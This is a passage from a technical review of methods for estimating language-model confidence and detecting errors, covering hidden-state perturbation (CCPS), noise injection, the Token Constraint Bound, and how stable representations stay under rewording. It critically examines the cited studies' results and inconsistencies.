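With several rival tokens, the shortest distance to a change in the top token is the smallest value of $(z_k - z_j)/\lVert w_k - w_j \rVert$ over all other tokens $j$. The token that gives this minimum may not be the one with the second-highest logit. If a token trails by 1.5 logits and its output vector is 0.5 from $w_k$, the hidden state must move 3 units before that token overtakes $k$. It must move only 2 units for a token that trails by 2.0 logits and has an output vector 1.0 away. The distance then contains information that the logit margin lacks. CCPS may overestimate this distance because it moves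 the hidden state along a blend of the directions to all the rivals.

### Results on exam questions

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 harder questions in 14 subjects. They also used an open-ended version of MMLU, in which the model wrote a short answer without seeing the options and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded it.

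The two strongest competitors also need training. LitCab learns a correction to the model's logits and takes its confidence from the corrected token probabilities. Calibration-Tuning fine-tunes the model to judge whether its own answer is right. The table gives AUROC, averaged over subjects:

| Test | Model | CCPS | LitCab | Calibration-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
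| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| MMLU, open-ended | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
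| | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On multiple-choice questions, CCPS ranked answers better than the other methods in seven of eight cases and tied with LitCab in the eighth. On open-ended questions, Calibration-Tuning had a higher AUROC than CCPS for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so one hidden state covers the whole decision, whereas a written answer has several tokens, some of which may affect only the phrasing.

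CCPS also had the lowest calibration error in all twelve cases, between 4.2% and 8.7%. However, some of the competing methods' figures are inconsistent, because a Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the calibration error. For LitCab with Qwen2.5-32B on multiple-choice MMLU, the reported calibration error of 43.2% implies a Brier score of at least 0.187, but the reported score is 0.159. The figures for Qwen2.5-14B also conflict, but only slightly. Either one number in each pair is wrong or the two come from different confidence scores.

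The simpler trained probes raise a more serious doubt. SAPLMA, a classifier that reads hidden states directly, had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51 on every test at all three layers tried, which is no better than guessing. The final hidden state determines all the logits, and therefore everything CCPS measures, so a well-trained classifier on that layer should find at least some of the same signal. SAPLMA's failure to find any suggests that something went wrong in training these baselines.

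### How much the perturbation adds

Moving the final hidden state $h$ by a distance $\varepsilon$ along $d$ changes the logits from $Wh$ to $Wh + \varepsilon Wd$, where $W$ is the fixed output matrix. The direction $d$ depends only on the original probabilities and $W$, so the original logits and $W$ determine every perturbed prediction. CCPS could therefore calculate all its inputs from the original logits and $W$, except for a few features that involve the length of the hidden state.

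The perturbation may still help, because it turns the distances between output embeddings into a form that a very small classifier can use and summarises how the whole distribution shifts when the leading token's probability falls. But it does not test whether the model's earlier computation was stable, because none of the layers runs again.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured which features mattered using SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's prediction among its inputs. The original entropy was consistently important, and higher entropy suggested an error. A large logit margin after the perturbation suggested a correct answer, as did needing a large perturbation to change the prediction. They conclude that the response to perturbation provides critical information beyond what the initial state provides.

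The analysis can't establish this. Their plots show the correlation between each feature's value and its SHAP score, which describes how consistently the feature pushes the prediction one way, so a feature with a tiny effect can have a correlation near 1. Many of the features also overlap, such as the margin before and after a small perturbation, and SHAP splits the credit between them. A direct test would train the same classifier on the 12 original features alone and compare its AUROC with the full version's. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not run that comparison or include a baseline that used the plain token probability.

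*Stability-Aware Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Reasoning*, by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), includes the kind of control missing here, although it perturbs the input. Gu and colleagues place a sequence of adjustable vectors before the question, add noise to them and have the model answer again. The model was correct more often on questions where its average confidence varied less between runs. This also held among questions with similar mean confidence, so stability contained some information that confidence lacked. However, the noise can change the text of the answer as well as its probability, so the variation in confidence partly reflects disagreement between repeated answers. Gu and colleagues note that their mathematical results concern robustness, and that the link to correctness is empirical.

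#### Later tests of CCPS

*Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that developed CCPS, tested it on five models that answer questions about images. The group trained every classifier on 20,000 questions from one dataset and tested it on 30,514 others, 59% of which came from six datasets absent from training. CCPS had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.73 for SAPLMA and 0.77 for a plain classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. With one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, CCPS fell to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

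This reverses the original study's ranking of the methods. The plain classifier had an advantage because the researchers tuned its settings but used the published ones for CCPS. SAPLMA also used its published settings, so tuning doesn't explain its ten-point lead. The models and questions were new, and CCPS may suit short text answers better than answers about images. Still, this is good evidence that the original comparison understated what a classifier can learn from an undisturbed hidden state.

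An outside group, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), also used CCPS as a baseline in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, but their comparison is hard to interpret. They expand the acronym differently and describe the baseline as contrastive learning on correct and incorrect activations, without mentioning perturbation. They also state that CCPS has not been shown to transfer to other benchmarks. The original study did train on one collection of question sets and test on MMLU, though both used the same answer formats.

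Long reasoning also limits this method. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to compute perturbations across thousands of tokens per answer. This seems too pessimistic about the computation required. Llama-3.1-8B's output matrix has about 525 million entries, so five extra multiplications by it take roughly a third as much computation as an ordinary pass through the model. Storing the full logits would take a lot of space, but a program could keep only the 75 features. It is probably harder to combine thousands of token scores into one judgement about the final answer.

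### Adding noise while the model writes

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) add noise earlier in the network, while the model writes a complete answer. They add it in roughly the top third of the layers (layers 20 to 32 in Llama-2-7B), to the output of the multi-layer perceptron, the block that processes each token's vector separately. The noise then passes through further computation, including attention in the later layers, and can change the words that follow.

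The method generates one noise vector per answer and adds it to the output of every chosen layer at every token. The vector's entries are random numbers between 0 and a maximum $\alpha$, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.11. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, a set of constants learned in training. Each answer therefore comes from a slightly different model, which stays the same throughout the answer.

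Liu, Pourreza and colleagues combine this with ordinary random sampling and collect ten answers per question. They extract the final result from each answer and compute entropy from how often each result occurs, much as semantic entropy is computed from groups of answers with the same meaning.

One of their example questions is how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two blue bolts and half as many white ones. If two of three responses give 3 and one gives 4, the score is 0.64. The score depends only on the final results, so differences in the wording of the reasoning don't affect it. Like any comparison of repeated answers, it can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time.

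#### The gain over ordinary sampling

The comparison covers five models and three datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and TriviaQA (short factual questions). The following AUROC values show how well the entropy detected errors, first without noise and then with it:

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
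| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.781 → 0.813 | 0.730 → 0.750 | 0.776 → 0.794 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The average gain was 4.4 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on CommonsenseQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues suggest that uncertainty accumulates over the written steps in the first two datasets, whereas TriviaQA requires only a short answer. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that their embedding noise worked much better on reasoning than on biographies.

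On TriviaQA, the choice of score mattered more than the noise. With Llama-2-7B, a length-normalised entropy based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.793 without noise and 0.799 with it. The entropy of the final answers reached only 0.751 with noise. Noise raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.757 to 0.772.

Noise seems to do more than make the answers more varied, since more random sampling did not work as well. The usual way to increase randomness is to raise the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. For Llama-2-7B on GSM8K without noise, AUROC rose from 0.661 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.724 at 0.8, then stopped improving. With noise at a temperature of 0.8, it reached 0.790.

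The results for weak noise in the same experiment are puzzling. At a temperature of 0.8, the weakest noise, with a maximum of 0.01, already raised AUROC to 0.776, achieving more than three quarters of the total gain. At 0.5, the weakest noise raised AUROC from 0.716 to 0.757, but noise three times as strong raised it to only 0.727. If noise causes the improvement, the effect should vanish as the noise approaches zero, but these figures don't show that. Part of the gain may come from chance or from some other difference between the runs. Running the noisy version of the program with the noise set to zero would separate these explanations.

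They also label errors in a way that favours the score. In their case study, a question counts as a hallucination if most of its ten answers are wrong. If all ten answers differ, at most one can be right, so the question automatically counts as a hallucination. High entropy and the hallucination label are therefore linked by definition, with or without noise. Labelling each question by one separate answer, produced without noise, would remove the link.

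#### Does the noise measure missing knowledge?

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues give the method a Bayesian interpretation. They say that ordinary sampling, which draws from one model's next-token distribution, captures mainly aleatoric uncertainty. A finite training set leaves many slightly different models plausible, and disagreement among those models would reflect epistemic uncertainty. Since nobody can compute the true distribution over plausible models, they use the noisy copies as a stand-in. *TokUR* relies on a similar interpretation of noise in the attention weights.

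They computed the answer entropy on the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, once with noise and greedy decoding, so that only the noise could change the answers, and once with sampling and no noise. The two scores had a correlation of 0.58. They regard this as weak enough to show that the two kinds of randomness capture different things.

The missing comparison is the correlation between entropies estimated from two separate batches of ordinary samples. That correlation would not be perfect either, because an entropy estimated from ten answers is uncertain. If it were 0.9, the figure of 0.58 would be fairly strong evidence of a second kind of uncertainty, but if it were 0.6, the figure would be no evidence at all.

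The stand-in distribution is also chosen for convenience. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues set the width of the noise by how well it detects errors on a validation set, rather than deriving it from the training data. The noise also isn't centred on the trained model, because it runs from 0 to $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.07$, every activation shifts upwards by 0.035 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.020 around that shift. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 24.1% with noise and 23.6% without it, which is evidence that the noisy copies are plausible models, but not that their disagreement measures missing knowledge.

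The location of the noise has little effect on the results. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.676 without noise to 0.700 with noise in the lower layers, 0.697 in the middle layers and 0.691 in the upper layers. Noise in the attention blocks also gave 0.691. If noise works about equally well in early and late layers, the gain can't be traced to a particular stage of the computation.

### The Token Constraint Bound in use

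Liu, Wang and colleagues also used the Token Constraint Bound to improve prompts. They sorted MMLU and GSM8K questions into "very confident" ones, which the model answered with high and stable accuracy, and "ambiguous" ones, for which accuracy was low or unstable, or the bound was low. They then revised the instructions and worked examples to raise both accuracy and the bound.

| Questions | Prompt | Accuracy | Average bound | Logit margin | Worst accuracy under small changes |
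|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, very confident | Original | 0.90 | 772 | 4.5 | 0.80 |
| | Revised | 0.95 | 1,025 | 6.0 | 0.90 |
| MMLU, ambiguous | Original | 0.40 | 1,983 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| | Revised | 0.70 | 2,734 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| GSM8K, very confident | Original | 0.85 | 2,407 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| | Revised | 0.92 | 4,411 | 5.8 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K, ambiguous | Original | 0.35 | 3,413 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| | Revised | 0.65 | 6,626 | 3.8 | 0.45 |

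Within each group, the revised prompts had a higher bound, higher accuracy and better results under small changes. Since the prompts were revised to raise both accuracy and the bound, the table can't show that raising the bound caused the improvement.

The bound ranked the groups in the wrong order. With the original prompts, it was more than twice as high on ambiguous MMLU questions as on very confident ones, although accuracy on the ambiguous questions was less than half as high. The order was also reversed on GSM8K. The logit margin ranked the groups correctly on both datasets.

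These figures should be treated with caution. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the table as "illustrative of observed trends", and some of its values are incompatible. For the ambiguous MMLU questions, it gives an average logit margin of 1.5 and an average effective vocabulary size of 1.01, but a margin of 1.5 requires a size of at least 1.4. The average bound is also easily skewed, because a single very confident prediction can have a value in the tens of thousands.

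In a text-generation experiment, they tracked the bound at each step while Llama-3.1-8B wrote a passage that was prone to repetition. The bound dropped sharply around steps 5 to 10 and 20 to 25, often when the second most likely token gained probability. An average over the whole passage, such as perplexity, would hide these drops. From about step 30, the bound was high and steady. They interpret this stability as a sign that the model had failed by getting stuck in a repetitive loop. The drops add little information beyond the token probabilities, since the two-token formula implies a low bound when the top two tokens have similar probabilities.

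In their main experiments, they report accuracy alongside the bound but do not measure how well the bound ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The arithmetic problem about Felix comes closest to such a test. They tried seven modified prompts that included the irrelevant remark, and the model was wrong every time with each of them. All seven had higher bounds than the original prompt, with the lowest at 10.4 compared with the original's 8.2. For this one question, choosing the prompt with the highest bound would have given a wrong answer.

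## Rewording the question: do stable representations go with correct answers?

Rewording is a disturbance that can occur in ordinary use. If a model gives different answers to "Is Sydney Australia's capital city?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", one of the people asking gets a wrong answer. The somewhat larger gaps for Okutomi's reworded items hint that rewording may also expose weaknesses that random noise misses.

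With rewording, researchers lose control over the size of the disturbance. Two versions of a question often differ in their number of tokens, so researchers can't subtract one sequence of embeddings from the other to get the denominator of the sensitivity ratio. Studies of rewording therefore report how far the hidden state moves, either on its own or compared with a reference distance inside the model.

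### Checking that the meaning stays the same

A rewording can also change what the question asks. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' text, points out that a model that answers both versions correctly is then counted as unstable.

One solution is to allow only very limited changes. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, replace the names in mathematics problems or rewrite amounts such as "$5" as "5 dollars", and discard any pair that becomes ambiguous. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) lets a language model rewrite the problem more freely but accepts the result only if it contains exactly the same numbers. That check would catch a changed number but miss a change from "at least" to "at most".

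Freer rewordings have to be checked for changes in meaning. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the reworded instructions had an average embedding similarity of 0.93, well above a commonly used threshold of 0.80, and three language models rated their similarity at 79% to 84% on average. These scores measure resemblance, and a sentence can closely resemble its own negation, so three people also judged whether each pair of prompts required the same task. *JudgeSense* relies on checking structural properties, such as whether both versions request the same set of answers, and acknowledges that this reduces the risk of a shift in meaning but does not eliminate it.

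Shi and colleagues had 20 people check that every version in their benchmark kept the original relation, task and intended answer, and revise or remove any that did not. This is one of the more thorough checks in this literature. But each reviewer worked on a separate part of the benchmark, so the study could not measure how often reviewers agreed.

### Measuring how far a fact moves

The benchmark contains 2,592 facts of 21 kinds, such as people's native languages, and 1,819 mathematics problems. Each item has an original question and variants that change its wording, format, surrounding context or language. For example, every variant for one fact asks for the native language of Aagje Deken, which is Dutch. There are 76,766 questions in total, about 17 per item.

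Shi and colleagues record the hidden state at the last token of each question. They use a linear map called the Jacobian lens to translate the states from different layers into the coordinates of the final layer, then average the states for all variants of one type, such as all translations.

The next step removes movement that has nothing to do with the particular fact. A question in French shifts the hidden state partly because it is in French, whatever it asks about. Shi and colleagues use the other items to find the rotation, scaling and shift that best carry the French states back to the original ones, then apply this correction $A$ to the item they are scoring. They divide the remaining distance by $\beta$, the median distance between the original states of two different items of the same kind:

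$$d = \frac{\lVert A(v_{\text{variant}}) - v_{\text{original}} \rVert}{\beta}$$

A value of 1 means that the variant lies as far from its original as a different fact typically does. The final score, latent state stability (LSS), takes the median of $d$ over the types of variant and averages it over the last quarter of the layers. If $D$ is the result,

$$\text{LSS} = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

so the score is 1 for no drift, 0.5 for a drift of 1 and 0.25 for a drift of 3.

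The correction removed between 93% and 96% of the squared movement, so an uncorrected distance would mostly measure the type of change the researcher made rather than anything about the individual fact.

The drift is still large after the correction. Qwen2.5-7B had an average LSS of 0.407 on facts, which implies an average drift of at least 1.46. This means a variant was, on average, further from its own original than a different fact of the same kind typically was. The model still answered 81% of the factual questions correctly.

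A companion score, knowledge topology stability (KTS), compares the distances between facts under two types of question. It takes the distances between all pairs of facts of one kind under each type, then computes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The score is 1 if the pairs have the same order from nearest to furthest under both types. KTS gives one score for a whole kind of fact, so it can't distinguish between two facts of the same kind.

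### Staying right is different from being right

To test whether stability is related to behaviour, Shi and colleagues kept only the items whose original form a model answered correctly. They held out one type of variant at a time, computed stability scores from the other types, and measured accuracy on the held-out type. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 83.8% on items with high LSS and 66.3% on items with low LSS. Accuracy was also higher on high-LSS items for all the other models and variant types they plotted.

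The effect is real but moderate. If the two groups are equally large, knowing an item's group predicts a later failure with an AUROC of about 0.62. The difference for KTS was bigger, 90.1% against 65.8%, but it is between different kinds of question, some of which may be easier to answer in any wording.

Shi and colleagues also added the scores to a classifier that already used features of the model's output. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC for predicting failures rose from 0.715 to 0.717 with LSS and to 0.733 with both scores. For Qwen2.5-3B, it rose from 0.599 to 0.610 with LSS and to 0.615 with both. LSS, which measures the movement of the individual fact and is the closest equivalent here to hidden-state sensitivity, added almost nothing for the larger model.

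Another of their experiments suggests why. They replaced the hidden state at a variant's last token with the one from the original question and let the model continue. Doing this in the last quarter of the layers produced the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the replacement came from a different fact of the same kind. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the model, the figures were 38% and 36%. The late hidden states therefore contain most of the coming answer, so changes in them probably overlap heavily with changes in the output probabilities.

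None of this measures how well stability detects errors, because the main test excludes every question the model initially got wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and that 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones are stable. Suppose also that rewording the question never changes a stable answer but changes half of the unstable ones. Stability then helps predict which correct answers will stay correct. But 60% of the answers in each group, stable and unstable, are correct, so stability wouldn't help a user tell whether an answer is correct.

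Shi and colleagues state that a model can represent a wrong association stably and get a high score for it. Testing error detection would require calculating the AUROC of LSS over all items, including those the model gets wrong. LSS can be calculated for every item because it doesn't require correct answers.

### Larger and more accurate models

The comparison covers 16 models from four families. The following figures are for some of the larger and smaller ones:

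| Model | Facts: accuracy | Facts: LSS | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: LSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.825 | 0.445 | 0.744 | 0.645 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.866 | 0.394 | 0.756 | 0.565 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.865 | 0.562 | 0.553 | 0.650 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.903 | 0.440 | 0.607 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.653 | 0.486 | 0.022 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.623 | 0.783 |

Larger, more accurate models can be either more or less stable. The largest Qwen and OLMo models were more accurate but less stable than the next size down, while the largest Gemma model was more accurate and more stable than the smallest.

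Gemma-3-1B solved about 2% of the mathematics problems, yet its LSS was higher than that of Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 76%. This is probably partly because LSS is measured before the model writes any reasoning. A small model can process different versions of a problem in much the same way and then fail to solve any of them.

Comparisons between models also depend heavily on how the score is defined. When Shi and colleagues used the raw hidden states instead of the Jacobian lens, the ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original. When they did not divide by $\beta$, the correlation was 0.23. The rankings of items changed less, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.65. The finding that stability predicts later accuracy within one model therefore deserves more confidence than any claim that one model is more stable than another.

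### Whether true and false statements stay apart

A hidden state might change without losing the information that matters. To examine this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negation, and machine translation into French and Spanish. For each alteration, they trained a new probe on the hidden states of the altered statements and measured its AUROC for telling true statements from false ones.

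Training a new probe each time is important because an old one can fail on altered text even if all the hidden states have only shifted together, as they do when the language changes. A new probe can adapt to such a shift, so if it also performs worse, the true and false statements have become harder to separate.

For simple factual statements in their original form, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.96. It fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. Haller and colleagues measure this with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens of a text. The AUROC also fell for a method that needs no hidden states, in which the model reads the statement and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". They summarise each decline by the slope of a line through the AUROC values, so a more negative number means a faster loss. These are the slopes for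 a small neural-network probe, with standard errors:

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −0.63 ± 0.29 | −0.50 ± 0.30 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

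Most of the slopes are clearly negative, but Gemma-3-4B had no clear decline on any dataset, so Haller and colleagues go too far when they conclude that separability degrades regardless of the model. A flat slope doesn't prove robustness, though, because a probe that separates the statements poorly at the start can't get much worse. They excluded the smallest Llama model from their size comparison for this reason.

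The sizes of the slopes are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with a single predictor a standardised slope can't be below −1, so −5.30 must be on some other scale. The slope also depends on how much an alteration raises the model's perplexity. If the same typos raise perplexity less in a 70-billion-parameter model, an equal loss of AUROC gives a steeper slope. So it is uncertain whether the largest Llama model is the most brittle.

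Llama-3.1-8B's representations were no more stable on questions it answered correctly. When Haller and colleagues repeated the test on only those MMLU questions, the AUROC was higher than for all questions together, but it declined at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53. The slope varied more by subject. Sociology and world history started with similar AUROC values, 0.80 and 0.83, but their slopes were −0.57 and −2.04. The history statements were about ten times as long, which may be part of the reason.

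The translation result fits poorly with the idea that unfamiliar text causes the decline, because translation hardly changed perplexity yet reduced the AUROC more than the other alterations did. Some of that loss may come from errors in the machine translation. Negation had no effect on the newly trained probes.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the loss of information. The harshest alteration inserts a punctuation mark every five characters, which few users would do and which may make a name unrecognisable. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original statements, then kept that layer for the altered ones. If the model separates misspelt statements better at a later layer, their probe would not detect the difference.

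A probe that reads truth from hidden states is likely to perform worse on messy text than on the clean statements used to test it. Without retraining, its performance can fall almost to chance. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction that separated honest from dishonest models' states with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions. On reworded questions, the same direction reached only 0.52 to 0.59, even when the rewording replaced individual words. Because the direction stayed fixed, this drop includes the effect of a shift in the hidden states as well as any real loss of separation.

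*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) is only weak evidence against this. Its correctness probe kept an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions, but the paraphrases only placed phrases such as "Simply put," before an unchanged answer. A probe could easily do well on those and still fail when the question's wording changes.

### Changing which statements count as true

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) also study the stability of truth judgements in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They do not alter the statements they test, such as "The city of Surat is located in India". Instead, they change the status of other statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. Some of these come from well-known fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and others contain invented names that should not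 appear in any model's training data ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

In the first of two experiments, Dies and colleagues relabel one group of statements as true, retrain a probe on the new labels, and count how many actually true statements the old probe classified as true but the new one does not. Retraining moves the probe's decision boundary but leaves the hidden states of the tested statements unchanged, so this experiment does not measure hidden-state sensitivity.

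In the second experiment, Dies and colleagues place 100 fictional or invented statements before the test statement and ask the model whether the test statement is true, false or neither. This probably changes the hidden states, but they record only the model's answer.

An early version of the study covers sixteen open models. Its counts give the following shares of previously accepted truths that the probe or the model then rejected:

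| Subject | New labels: invented | New labels: fictional | Added text: invented | Added text: fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.3% | 0.4% | 59% | 43% |
| Medical indications | 5.8% | 0.8% | 66% | 60% |
| Word definitions | 47% | 5.9% | 53% | 45% |

Unfamiliar, invented statements did more damage than familiar fiction in every comparison. A later version with 21 models reaches the same general conclusion.

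When Dies and colleagues labelled statements about invented cities as true, the probe for city locations rejected 2.3% of the truths it had previously accepted, barely more than the 2.0% it rejected when they labelled random vectors as true. The difference was large only for word definitions, at 47% compared with 3.8% for random vectors.

The arrangement of the hidden states may explain part of this. Invented statements lay close to real true and false ones, while fictional statements formed a separate group. Labelling a nearby group as true forces a linear probe to move its boundary through the region containing the real statements, but relabelling a distant group has little effect on how the probe classifies them. In the later version, Dies and colleagues argue that such lexical and representational differences can't account for the whole effect.

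In the experiment with added text, familiar fiction was almost as disruptive as invented statements. A hundred made-up claims may lead a model to treat everything that follows as part of a story, so a large share of the effect may have little to do with unfamiliarity. The rates also cover only true statements, so every change in the model's judgment is a mistake. The results therefore don't show whether a false belief would have been easier to change.

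### Larger movement goes with a changed answer

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. They directly compared how far the models' representations moved when a change to the input altered the answer and when it didn't. They shifted the picture by a few pixels, cropped, scaled or rotated it, wrote distracting text on it, or had the language model Qwen3-8B rephrase or translate the question. They instructed Qwen3-8B to preserve the meaning but describe no separate check that it did. In one case, a shift of two pixels changed the answer to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" from yes to no.

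For hundreds of examples, Rosenfeld and colleagues took the original input, an altered version that kept the answer and an altered version that changed it. At each layer, they measured how far each altered version's activations were from the original's. On average, the activations for the version that changed the answer were at least as far away at every layer, and usually further. The gap between the two distances narrowed towards the last layers for changes to the image, while for rephrased questions it narrowed and then widened again near the end.

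The comparison doesn't divide the distances by the size of the input change, and it doesn't appear to match the two versions for size. A 30-degree rotation probably moves the activations further than a shift of a few pixels, and it may also change more answers. Some of the gap could therefore reflect larger input changes rather than greater sensitivity. Comparing only changes of the same type and strength would remove much of the problem.

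Even a perfectly controlled version of this result would link movement to changed answers, not to wrong ones. The distance between two hidden states is the same in both directions, so it can't show which answer is correct. Suppose the original wording gets the right answer, a new wording gets the wrong one, and the two hidden states are 10 units apart. If the researcher had started with the new wording, the hidden state would still have moved 10 units, but the answer would have changed from wrong to right.

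*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore reports how often rewording makes a correct answer wrong separately from how often it makes a wrong answer correct. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers that stayed the same through every change were correct more often than average, but this signal comes from comparing answers, not activations.

The measurement also needs to end before the answer begins. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compared embeddings of the question together with the model's answer, and found larger distances for the rewordings that led to a wrong answer. But some of that distance comes from differences in the answers' text, as in Jaca and colleagues' diverging runs.

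Han and colleagues look for the layer at which two versions of a mathematics problem diverge inside a text-only model. They apply the output matrix to the hidden state at each layer, which gives the token the model would favour if it stopped there. When a small change of name or number format turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the favoured tokens first differed about two layers earlier than for the other problems. In Mistral-7B, for example, they first differed at layer 9.1 on average, compared with layer 11.6 for the other problems.

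They also calculated how often the difference between the two versions grew from one layer to the next. This predicted the change to a wrong answer with an AUROC of 0.68 for Mistral-7B, 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison group contains every other problem, so problems the model got wrong both times count the same as those it got right both times. Even with that definition, the signal was weak for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

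## How sensitivity compares with output-level confidence signals

A researcher can also reword a question and compare only the model's answers. This works with any model that accepts text, so it is the most direct competitor to hidden-state sensitivity. Both methods change the input, but hidden-state sensitivity also requires access to the model's internals, which is justified only if it provides information that the outputs don't.

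### Rewording the question and reading only the answers

Suppose a model always answers No to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and Yes to "Sydney is Australia's capital city, isn't it?" If a researcher asks the first question ten times, all ten answers agree and self-consistency is perfect. If the researcher instead asks each question five times, the answers split evenly, which shows that they depend on the phrasing.

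Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, use this idea to detect errors. They fix the number of answers per question and spread them over several paraphrases. In the main comparison, the model answers either six paraphrases once each or the original question six times, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. They report that sampling across paraphrases improves calibration without reducing accuracy. However, they measure calibration by AUROC, so the improvement is in how well the score ranks answers, not in calibration in the usual sense.

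Their score treats each answer as a vector $Y$ and measures how widely the vectors spread. If $\theta$ is the paraphrase, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{tr}\,\text{Cov}(Y) = \text{tr}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\text{Cov}(Y \mid \theta)\bigr] + \text{tr}\,\text{Cov}_\theta\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\bigr)$$

The trace, tr, sums the variances over all dimensions. The first term on the right is the average spread among answers to a single wording, and the second is the spread between the average answers to different wordings. Unlike semantic entropy, which puts answers into separate groups, this score also reflects partial similarity between answers.

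Cox and colleagues then calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from the wording. With $U_e$ for the spread between wordings and $U_t$ for the total, the prompt sensitivity ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{U_e + \epsilon}{U_t + 2\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.0001$$

The small constant prevents division by zero, but it also produces a ratio of 0.5 when a model answers every paraphrase identically. Small samples cause a larger problem. If the wording made no difference and the six answers varied only by chance, two paraphrases with three answers each would still give a ratio of about 0.2, and three paraphrases with two answers each would give about 0.4. With one answer per paraphrase, as in the main comparison, the ratio is about 1 because the spread within a wording can't be measured. The total can still help detect errors in that case, but the ratio can't be used to attribute them to the wording.

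Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, remove the random sampling altogether. They write $k$ paraphrases, let the model answer each by greedy decoding, and record the share of answers that match the most common one:

$$\text{PC@}k = \frac{\max_a \lvert\{i : a_i = a\}\rvert}{k}$$

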